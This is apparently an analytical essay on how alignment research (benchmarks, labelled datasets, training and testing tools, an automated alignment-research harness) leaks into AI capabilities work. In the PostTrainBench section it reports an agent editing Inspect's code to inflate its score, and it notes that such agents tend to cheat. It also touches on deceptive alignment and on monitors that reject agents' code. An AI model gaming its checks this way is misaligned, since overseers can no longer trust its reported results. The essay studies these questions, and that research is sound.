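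The second reason is *contamination*, which means that a model's training data included test material. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies on each task, and all three could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of the description and the repair, including line numbers. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks that had been in their training data, because that data contained details that the faulty tests required and the descriptions left out.

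This is a documented case of models training on a benchmark's answers, but it is weak evidence of a leak. The code and its repairs were already public, and companies were collecting such code for training anyway. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models had probably seen the tasks. Memorizing 500 repairs also raises a model's score much more than its ability to repair unfamiliar code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. A model that scores 80.3% is therefore presumably passing some of the broken tasks.

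### From test to practice environment

SWE-bench Verified provides a task, a place to work on it and a program that decides whether the attempt succeeded, which is nearly everything that reinforcement learning needs. To make the benchmark easier and more reliable to run, OpenAI and the original researchers packaged it in containers, which give every attempt an identical software set-up. A training run also needs this, since it may involve a very large number of attempts.

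The best-documented training of this kind is that of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used rules to check answers and did not start from a safety benchmark. OpenAI has not described anyone using the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks as a training environment, and a developer who did so could no longer use them to test the model.

A developer has little reason to use those 500 tasks anyway, because anyone can make similar ones from other public projects by finding a problem that has been fixed, restoring the old code and keeping the tests that came with the fix. This method comes from the original SWE-bench, which was not a safety project. OpenAI added quality control. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the original tasks because their tests might reject correct solutions, and in training such a test would penalize a model for a correct solution. OpenAI published all of these reviews, so developers can use them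 to learn which faults to avoid when building training tasks.

### Labels that others can train on

Labelled datasets need less adaptation than tests because researchers collected them for training. Anthropic has published some of the human feedback it used to fine-tune Claude, along with its research on RLHF and *red-teaming*, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. *The Claude 3 Model Family* also describes how Anthropic paid people to choose between model outputs, rate them and attack the models. Anthropic used this work mainly for technical safety research, but it also used some of it to train its models.

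Human feedback from alignment research therefore helped train a commercial product. But Anthropic could have used its own data without publishing it, and it does not report how much the data improved Claude. Publication matters more for other developers, who can use the published comparisons to train a reward model without hiring labellers. Comparisons of helpfulness can make a model better at ordinary requests, while comparisons of harmlessness mostly teach it what to refuse.

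PRM800K, the dataset of step labels that OpenAI released with its work on process supervision, is closer to capabilities because every label concerns whether a step in a math solution is correct. The labels are the expensive part of the method, and the release made them available to everyone.

Free labels don't solve the problems that made DeepSeek abandon process rewards. The labels in PRM800K also cover only solutions that OpenAI's models wrote for one collection of competition problems, so a developer working with a different model or subject may need new labels.

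### How much of a safety score is capability?

If more capable models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. They measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks follow general capabilities, using 26 chat models for most of the language-model tests.

They first reduced each model's results on 12 capabilities benchmarks to a single number:

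1. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the others.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. For chat models, this one combination captured 70.8% of all the variation in the table.
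3. They multiplied each model's rescaled results by these weights and added them up:

capabilities score = w₁ × (result on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (result on benchmark 12)

Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, scored 4.85. A Qwen model with only half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which looks only at ranks. For n models without ties, it is

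ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose four models rank in the same order on both tests, except that the third and fourth have swapped places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. An identical order gives 100% and a reversed order gives −100%.

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer:

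| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
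| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capabilities, including tests of what a model knows about ethics. Scores on two tests of how a model behaves tended to fall as capabilities rose. The small correlations for Discrim-Eval and GCG are compatible with no real relationship, because with 26 models, chance alone would produce correlations between about −39% and 39% in 19 cases out of 20.

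Even the choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capabilities measure. Researchers often assess calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that are correct at each level of confidence. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the calibration error alone.

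### What the correlations show

A high correlation between safety scores and capabilities means that a developer can expect a better safety score just by building a stronger model. The property being measured may still be important, and work on it may not make models more capable. For example, a method might make a given model more truthful without improving anything else, even though TruthfulQA scores would still rise with capabilities across models of different sizes.

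Rein and colleagues built GPQA to compare ways of supervising a model, so they cared most about how often the supervisor reached the right answer. Ren and colleagues instead ranked models by the models' own answers, which is how developers use the test. Their 77.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about the oversight experiments, though they also complain that much work on scalable oversight amounts to getting better answers in mathematics and science.

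They reply to such objections that an author's intentions rarely control how others use a benchmark. For example, BBQ, a test for social bias, includes the second of its two parts only as a comparison. That part had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, but Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety measure.

A low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. A strongly negative correlation doesn't prevent leaks. WMDP contains questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and the researchers reversed its scores because they count hazardous knowledge as unsafe. Anyone who undoes the reversal has a test that tracks capabilities as closely as QuALITY does.

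The figures also describe models from early 2024. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness tests measured something separate from capabilities when they first appeared, and only later became correlated with them. They therefore advise developers to repeat the analysis as training methods change.

### Keeping some tests in reserve

Contamination is a much bigger problem in a test for deception than in a coding benchmark. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan warned about companies training against such tests and recommended keeping some safety evaluations "in reserve" to get a better idea of how models will behave in use. They also expected future models to read about safety tests on the internet, and doubted that any filter would remove all of this material.

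SWE-bench Verified shows that a company can train on a published test without intending to. Code at least has an independent check, because customers soon notice if a program doesn't work. If a model has learned to pass a deception test without becoming honest, its users may not notice.

OpenAI now recommends putting benchmarks behind passwords and filtering training data for canary strings, unusual character sequences that mark a document as test material. These measures help prevent developers from training on a benchmark by accident, but they don't stop anyone from doing it deliberately. GPQA, for example, was available as a password-protected download, and a developer with the password could still train on it. A private test is safer, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs it, and other safety researchers can't use it to improve their methods.

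### A benchmark that weighs its own release

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had to decide how much of *ABC-Bench*, their biosecurity benchmark, to publish. It gives AI agents with access to software tools three tasks: designing DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments from the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and writing a program for a laboratory robot. Biologists with programming experience averaged between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1 on the three tasks, and every model the team could score did better than the median biologist.

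They published the instructions for the first and third tasks but withheld those for the second. In their impact statement, they accept that a paper like this can draw attention to dangerous possibilities. They argue that the benefits outweigh this risk because AI companies already use the benchmark to test models before release, and because the public literature already documents the capabilities the tasks cover.

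That last argument applies to only two of the tasks. The paper says elsewhere that the disguising task has no published protocol, and suggests this is why it is the hardest task for models. Withholding its instructions was therefore a sensible exception.

The statement covers misuse but not the possibility that a developer might train on the tasks. Liu and colleagues wanted scoring that was objective, reproducible and fast enough to test many models, and a developer would want the same from a training environment. The risk of a leak seems small here, because two models already had perfect scores on the robot task and another had a perfect score on the fragment task (though it refused more than half of the attempts). There was more room for improvement on the disguising task, where the best model scored 0.78.

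### Predicting the use of a dataset

In November 2023, a reader of the GPQA paper could have predicted that developers would use the benchmark to measure their models' progress. Its questions were difficult, a program could grade the answers, and it came with experts' scores to beat. Ren and colleagues found that intuition is a poor guide to which safety benchmarks have scores that rise with general capabilities, but researchers can find out before publishing a benchmark by running it on about two dozen existing models.

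Whether developers will train on a dataset depends on details such as its size and licence. GPQA's 448 questions are too few to teach a model much science, while PRM800K was large enough to train a reward model on its own. A small set of tasks can still be useful for training if it comes with a method for making thousands more and a program that checks them. A licence that forbids training may deter a careful company, but it can't remove copies already in other collections of text and code.

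How easily benchmark answers can be checked is likely to change most. Now that models have saturated the tests that are easy to mark, Epoch AI suggests having the human judges who assess people's work, such as law review articles and short stories, assess AI systems' work too. Such a benchmark is slow and expensive to run, so it makes a poor training environment until someone trains a model to do the judging.

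## How do tools built for alignment research end up serving capabilities research?

A benchmark is most useful to people who care about the subject it tests, but a library for training models or a program for testing them can help with almost any experiment. This is because alignment and capabilities researchers do much of the same work, such as preparing data, adjusting a network, testing it and tracking the results.

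Software also spreads more easily than an idea, because a team that reads about a new method still has to write working code, and many never do. A good library saves most of that work on the first experiment and every later one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes RLHF experiments as hard to run because they have many interacting parts, and credits libraries with opening the research to more people.

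A tool usually helps each user only a little. For example, a library that cut a ten-day experiment to nine days would let a researcher run about 11% more experiments a year. If every capabilities researcher used it and the saving acted like extra labour, software progress would be about 6% faster under the formula Tadepalli uses, or about 0.6% faster if only a tenth of them used it.

### From OpenAI's code to TRL

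Ziegler and colleagues released the code for their 2019 work on human feedback, and OpenAI later released code for its work on summaries. Both influenced TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. TRL includes a version of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm that early RLHF used. In Hugging Face's documentation page *Trainer*, TRL's developers write that this version "largely follows" the structure in Ziegler and colleagues' paper and code, and they call their trainer "heavily inspired" by the summarization code. The newer documentation page, *PPO Trainer*, still lists both OpenAI repositories as references.

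The main function in that trainer takes a list of prompts, a list of the model's answers and a list of scores. The scores can come from a reward model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks sums, so a user can replace the objective by passing in different scores. *RLSF* (2024) replaced human preferences with feedback from symbolic reasoning tools. This required changes to TRL only because TRL accepted one score per answer and the method used one for each token. The work was done on four graphics chips of an already old type.

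TRL has since changed along with the field. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes how the field moved from PPO to methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. Methods such as GRPO followed, a form of reinforcement learning whose reward often comes from automatically checking mathematics or code. By March 2026, TRL offered more than 75 methods and had 3 million downloads a month. Two other popular packages, Unsloth and Axolotl, are built on it.

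OpenAI's alignment code deserves only part of the credit for TRL. TRL's PPO trainer descends from that code, according to the documentation, but GRPO came from DeepSeek. The stable trainers that Hugging Face names include GRPO and DPO but not PPO. Much of TRL's current use may therefore owe little to the 2019 code, beyond its help in starting the project. The download figure also overstates the number of users, since automated systems often download the same package many times.

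### Inspect and TransformerLens

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, a program for testing language models, in 2024. It was clearly a general-purpose tool from the start. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists coding and reasoning first among the things Inspect measures. UK AISI also offers a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests for it, including most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report.

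Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave up its own testing framework after trying Inspect for three months, citing features that "would take us months to build ourselves". The same features could save a capabilities team months of work too.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used Inspect to test whether AI agents can make other models more capable. Each agent received a small model that had only been pretrained, a target benchmark and ten hours on one chip. The agents could measure their progress during the run. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model to raise its score on a coding test from 0% to 28.7%, then trained it again and reached 37.3%. In an early version of the experiment, another agent edited Inspect's code to inflate its score.

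A testing tool can therefore guide training even if its scores never serve as rewards. It is less clear whether large developers also use Inspect's scores as rewards. Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI* explains how to run Inspect on agents in OpenEnv, a framework for environments that developers can also use for reinforcement learning. Developers could thus test and train agents in the same environments, but the guide is about testing.

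All the agents in PostTrainBench relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and ran it with either TRL or Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer. Hugging Face now plans to have TRL print warnings that an agent can act on, for instance when rewards barely differ between answers. If agents become heavy users of such libraries, the number of people using them will be a poor guide to how many experiments they support.

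There is much less evidence that TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining and changing a model's internal activity, has served capabilities research. Hobbhahn and Chan argue in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that such tools can speed up capabilities work. This is a reason to expect leaks from TransformerLens, but it doesn't identify one.

### The automated alignment researcher

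The strongest recent case is a tool that does much of the research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. They worked on one failure at a time:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
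2. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, then chose a method to try.
3. The agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor read the code and rejected it if it used test data or learned from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result to a forum that all five agents could read. The agent then started again with a new method, for up to 48 hours in all.

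For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (maximum score − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test closed half of the gap to the maximum score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the geometric mean is about 0.29, while the ordinary average is 0.37. If any share is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on only one test.

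According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

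### What happened to general capabilities

The methods the agents found did not appear to make the models more capable as a side effect, and if anything made them slightly less so. Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and following precise instructions. Among the ten methods they reported, knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight cases and mathematics scores in seven. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

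These methods still passed the capability check, because it rejected a model only if its score dropped by more than chance could plausibly explain. With 200 or 300 questions per test, that meant a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Anthropic's summary overstates this by describing the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities", although it adds that the methods may have harmed abilities nobody measured.

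### Changing the score

A leak is more likely to come from the *harness*, the software that organizes the agents' work, than from the methods the agents found. Anthropic published the harness so that others could align their own models with it. To use it for capabilities research, a developer would replace the safety benchmarks with, say, mathematics tests and rewrite the agents' instructions. The scoring formula works for any test with a maximum score, and the harness already runs three capability tests. The developer could also drop the rule against learning from stronger models, which would probably make the task easier.

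The parts of the harness that seemed to help most have nothing to do with safety. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature survey reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Agents working on mathematics would presumably benefit from shared notes too.

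Chen and colleagues' discussion of what could go wrong covers failures that nobody has a test for, slow feedback and cheating by the agents, but not the use of their harness for capabilities research. They come closest when they warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". Easier feedback is also a reason to expect the same loop to work well with a capability score.

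An earlier Anthropic experiment had an objective even closer to capabilities. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This matters for alignment because people may one day have to supervise systems more able than themselves. But the agents' score rose as the strong model got better at its task, reaching 1 if it matched a model trained on the correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The code for that experiment is also public.

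PostTrainBench, which came out five months before Chen and colleagues' paper, shows what a similar loop looks like with a capability score:

| | Chen and colleagues | Rank and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model to improve | Already trained as an assistant, 2–7 billion parameters | Fresh from pretraining, 1.7–4 billion parameters |
| Target | Three to five tests of one alignment failure | One test, such as mathematics, science or coding |
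| Time | About 30 minutes of training per method, up to 48 hours in all | 10 hours in all |
| Help for the agents | Literature survey, forum and leaderboard | Web access, but no starter code or data |
| Check for side effects | Three capability tests | None |

The best agent in PostTrainBench raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the official assistants built from the same models scored 51.1%. Much of the gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the untrained models scored 18.1% when their prompts included a few examples. Agents could outperform the official assistants on a narrow target. One trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%.

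Other teams soon added structure to this loop. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several of their systems. One keeps a shared pool of data and a record of what has worked, and another gives the agent set procedures for planning, training and testing. *TrainExplorer* (2026) presents another system and compares it with some of these. All of these systems take their task from PostTrainBench, so capabilities researchers did not need Anthropic's harness to get started. Chen and colleagues cite PostTrainBench as evidence that such agents tend to cheat, so alignment researchers also learned from a capabilities benchmark.

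### Who gains from a public tool?

The largest developers probably gain least from the publication of these tools, because they have their own software and engineers to maintain it. Anthropic could use its harness before anyone else saw it, and had already tried a version on one of its advanced models. In that trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would fix ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. If this leads to cheaper alignment training, Anthropic could spend the savings on capabilities, but those savings would not come from publication.

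TRL's design also suits smaller groups. According to Hugging Face's own comparison of training libraries, TRL needs only one chip and standard software, but has no built-in way to split the calculations within a layer across several chips. A rival library, veRL, is much harder to set up, but its developers have tested it on a model with 671 billion parameters. A university team would probably choose TRL, while a company training a very large model would need something like veRL or its own system.

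Small groups also have many alternatives to Anthropic's harness. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% had publicly released code. One more public harness adds less when so many already exist, unless it works much better than the others. Anthropic's may be better in some respects, but nobody has compared it with the PostTrainBench systems on the same capability task.

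A tool that helps small groups can still affect the largest models later. The designers of H3 and Mamba tested their ideas on models far smaller than commercial ones, and companies later built related layers into very large models. A tool that lets many more people run such experiments could produce a few ideas that improve the largest models, though tracing those ideas back to the tool would be very hard.

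### What a reader could have known

Anyone who read these tools' code could have seen that their objectives were replaceable. TRL's PPO trainer accepts any list of scores, Inspect runs whatever test a user gives it, and the formula in Anthropic's harness works for mathematics as well as for honesty. A reader could also have guessed who would benefit most by looking at how much hardware and engineering each tool requires.

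The number of users was much harder to foresee. TRL's developers write that they never decided to turn their research code into a library, and realized it had become one only after other projects depended on it. In 2026 they still called its full reach "hard to measure", because most people use it privately. Before releasing a tool, its developers can measure how much time it saves on an experiment. To estimate the leak, they would also need to know how many capabilities researchers will adopt it, and how many of those would otherwise have used something nearly as good.

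## Which leaks can be foreseen at publication, and which appear only after adoption?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads.

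A published method becomes hard to control almost at once, because readers keep what they have learned. Other results are easier to control later. OpenAI could stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and Anthropic could suspend access to Claude Fable 5 because its customers never had a copy of the model.

It is harder to test whether a leak could have been foreseen at publication than whether it appeared after adoption. Anyone judging now what a reader in 2022 could have foreseen already knows what happened. Predictions written at the time are better evidence, and a few alignment papers contain them.

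### The X-Risk Sheet

The questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022 has 15 questions. The first eight concern how the work might reduce existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The last leaves room for anything else. The six in between are about capabilities:

- **Question 9:** How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
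- **Question 10:** What is one way in which it hastens general capabilities or existential risk?
- **Question 11:** Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
- **Question 12:** Does it help research towards any of 19 general goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions?
- **Question 13:** In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
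- **Question 14:** Does the work make AI safer along with, or as a result of, making it more capable?

Authors answer questions 9 and 10 in writing and tick a box for each other question that applies. Question 10 is meant to make them argue against their own paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer settles whether the work is worth doing.

Question 12 would have flagged InstructGPT, since helpfulness and carrying out instructions are on the list. But the sheet came out after InstructGPT, so this is weak evidence of how well the sheet works on new research.

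Question 8, in the first group, covers the opposite problem. Authors tick it if their approach strongly trades off against capabilities or economic value, because developers are then unlikely to adopt the approach unless regulation forces them to. A paper with no ticks for questions 8, 11, 12 and 14 would describe a safety method that sacrifices little capability or economic value and offers developers little beyond safety. The anomaly detectors on Hendrycks and Mazeika's chart fit this description, but few methods do.

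The sheet has no question about who will use a result, how much they will gain or when, and it doesn't require probabilities. A completed sheet can therefore show whether authors foresaw a kind of use, but it rarely shows whether they foresaw its size or timing.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in example sheets for five papers that had already been out for some time. The sheets are therefore not forecasts, but two of them contain useful cases. One covers a paper they had helped write, which introduced 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team had modified Hugging Face's Transformers library so that GPT-2 produced text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge in the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but they left question 12 unticked because the change was a minor part of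 the work and other tools already offered similar speedups.

The other case is adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. The method seemed unlikely to leak into capabilities because it made networks less accurate on ordinary inputs and needed considerably more computation to train them. But other researchers later found that a form of it improved language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought this was a one-off gain with little room for more. Even so, a method that measurably reduces capabilities when it is published can increase them in another kind of network.

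### A correct warning about reward models

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) contains the clearest prediction of a leak among the completed sheets. It examines how RLHF is affected when the people giving feedback have different expertise. A chemist may judge an answer about solvents reliably but one about contract law poorly, yet RLHF methods normally treat all comparisons alike.

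They added a number β to the Bradley–Terry formula to describe how reliable a teacher is on a given question:

P(teacher prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

If A is better by two points, the usual formula (β = 1) gives it an 88% chance of being picked. With β = 0.1, the chance falls to 55%.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea with four simulated teachers and two simple control tasks. When the algorithm always consulted the most expert teacher, the average final score rose from 259 to 890 in a walking task. In a pole-balancing task, it rose from 396 to 756, though the results varied widely between the five runs. The researchers also told the algorithm how expert each teacher was, which is information no real developer would have.

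They answered the question about hastening capabilities by pointing out that reward models had already brought "remarkable improvement" in language generation. They expected better reward models to bring further gains in the most advanced systems. They also thought reward models might reduce the expertise needed to train AI systems, so that more people could train them for antisocial purposes. On balance, they expected improvements in reward models to reduce existential risk, but were unsure.

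Daniels-Koch and Freedman's general warning in 2022 was correct. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and DeepSeek later reported better results in subjective evaluations after using model feedback. But they were extending a trend, and the InstructGPT results were already public, so the prediction was fairly easy. They did not foresee that simple rules for checking answers would replace learned reward models in training R1-Zero to reason.

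The researchers' warning was also about reward models in general. They wrote that their own paper did not directly advance capabilities on any applied task, which is true because its experiment used simulated teachers. Showing that the paper itself leaked would require finding a developer that chose its human labellers differently because of it. Hiring experts to judge expert work is obvious enough that most developers would have thought of it without a paper.

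### Two predictions that are hard to score

Zou, Phan and colleagues expected almost no capability gain from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which aimed to read and change concepts such as honesty inside a language model. They recorded this expectation in the paper's X-risk sheet. Two of the coauthors, Hendrycks and Mazeika, had designed the sheet, so the team knew it about as well as anyone could.

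To find a direction for honesty, the researchers ask a model to pretend to be an honest person making a statement and then a dishonest one. They record the network's internal activity in each case as a list of numbers, subtract one list from the other and rescale the difference. After doing this for many pairs, they use principal component analysis to find the direction v along which the differences vary most. They can then score new text:

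honesty score = v · h

where h is the network's activity as it reads the text. To steer the model, they add a multiple of such a direction to its activity, or train small add-on modules to produce a similar change. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, their methods raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over simply asking the model.

On the sheet, Zou and colleagues argued that the work "is not improving general capabilities in any broad way" because it only nudges the behaviour of a fixed model. The harm they could imagine was a social one, that companies and countries might race harder if people came to think researchers could detect deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own.

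The argument about capabilities is plausible, but the paper's appendix gives a reason to doubt it. It has prompts for finding directions other than honesty, including one for whether the answer to a science question is correct and another for reading comprehension. A developer could therefore replace honesty with correctness and use the method to pick the best of several answers in any subject where the model's activity contains information about which one is right.

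The phrase "in any broad way" also has no threshold. If somebody steered a model to score three points higher on a reasoning test, Zou and colleagues could reasonably call the gain narrow, and a critic could call it a leak. The prediction about racing is also hard to score because no one can separate one paper's effect on international competition from other causes.

Goodfire's later work with probes is related but doesn't settle the matter. It left Gemma's general capabilities nearly unchanged, which fits the argument, but it also made rewards much cheaper to compute, which could help with training models for many other purposes. A method that barely changes one model's abilities may still help a developer train the next model. Probes are older than *Representation Engineering*, so this work doesn't count for or against the paper's prediction.

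Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for ways to catch mistakes when no human knows the right answer. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

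They applied such rules to legal judgements, forecasts and chess. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. But doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

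Fluri and colleagues wrote, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." They accepted that others might make models more capable by training them to pass the paper's checks, but said that this risk applies to all research on evaluation and was not particularly likely here.

They identified the right mechanism, which is that a consistency check needs no correct answers and so could provide an inexpensive reward for training. Their review of earlier work also mentions that some learning methods already enforce consistency when labels are expensive, so a reader could have made the connection.

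It is less clear that the training would make a model more capable. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, its failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, so stronger play brought more consistency. The results for language models were mixed. In one version of the forecasting tests, GPT-4 gave badly inconsistent probabilities for an event and its opposite in 3% of cases, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 broke Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, in 69% of cases, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5.

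Removing ideas makes this prediction almost impossible to score. If no leak follows, that may be because Fluri and colleagues withheld the dangerous part, or because it was never very useful. Outsiders can't tell what they removed or whether somebody else has since published it.

### Easy predictions and clear misses

Some forecasts are right because there was little to predict. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) discusses whose values AI should follow at the level of individuals, organizations, nations and the world. Hou and Green expected it to hasten AI only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might. They were almost certainly right, since a philosophical framework with no algorithm, data or code would very rarely lead to capability gains.

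These sheets contain one correct warning that was fairly easy to make, one reassurance that was easy to give, and two predictions that nobody can score with confidence. None is clearly wrong, partly because the authors committed to so little.

Bai and colleagues correctly predicted that their method could serve objectives other than harmlessness. Nanda was right that interpretability could assist RLHF. He also expected it to improve capabilities, but Goodfire measured a clear improvement only in alignment. The nearest to a miss was the expectation in the LessWrong post on H3 and Hyena that such designs would not reach the state of the art.

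Forecasters overlook leaks more often than they predict them wrongly, as the papers on InstructGPT and the automated alignment researcher show. Counting only wrong predictions would leave out the overlooked leaks and make foresight look better than it is.

### How well can experts judge research in advance?

Asking more people, or asking AI models, could improve predictions. Tests of *research taste*, the ability to recognize promising research, give an idea of how well this might work.

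*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers read each group of three proposals, scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, and estimated agreement rose to 68%. They then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimate to 77%. Some of the original disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

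The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. If the pairs were independent, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so this result is only slightly better than chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that compared answers to different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

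General ability did not seem to help much. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. However, the benchmark has only 92 pairs, which is too few to rank models reliably.

The human figure of 77% has weaknesses too. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The figure also measures how often researchers agree rather than how often they are right, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

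*TASTE* also tests judgment of research quality, not of side effects. A researcher could judge very well whether a new monitoring method will work and never consider who else might want it. But someone who can't tell whether a method will work will struggle to predict how much others will gain from it, so the result is a reason for caution about forecasts of how large a leak will be.

*TastyBench* comes closer to testing predictions of adoption. It gave models summaries of papers and asked them to rank pairs by how fast each paper would gather citations. The models did quite badly. *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research. Citations are also an imperfect measure of adoption, because developers can use a method without publishing anything and authors often cite work they never used.

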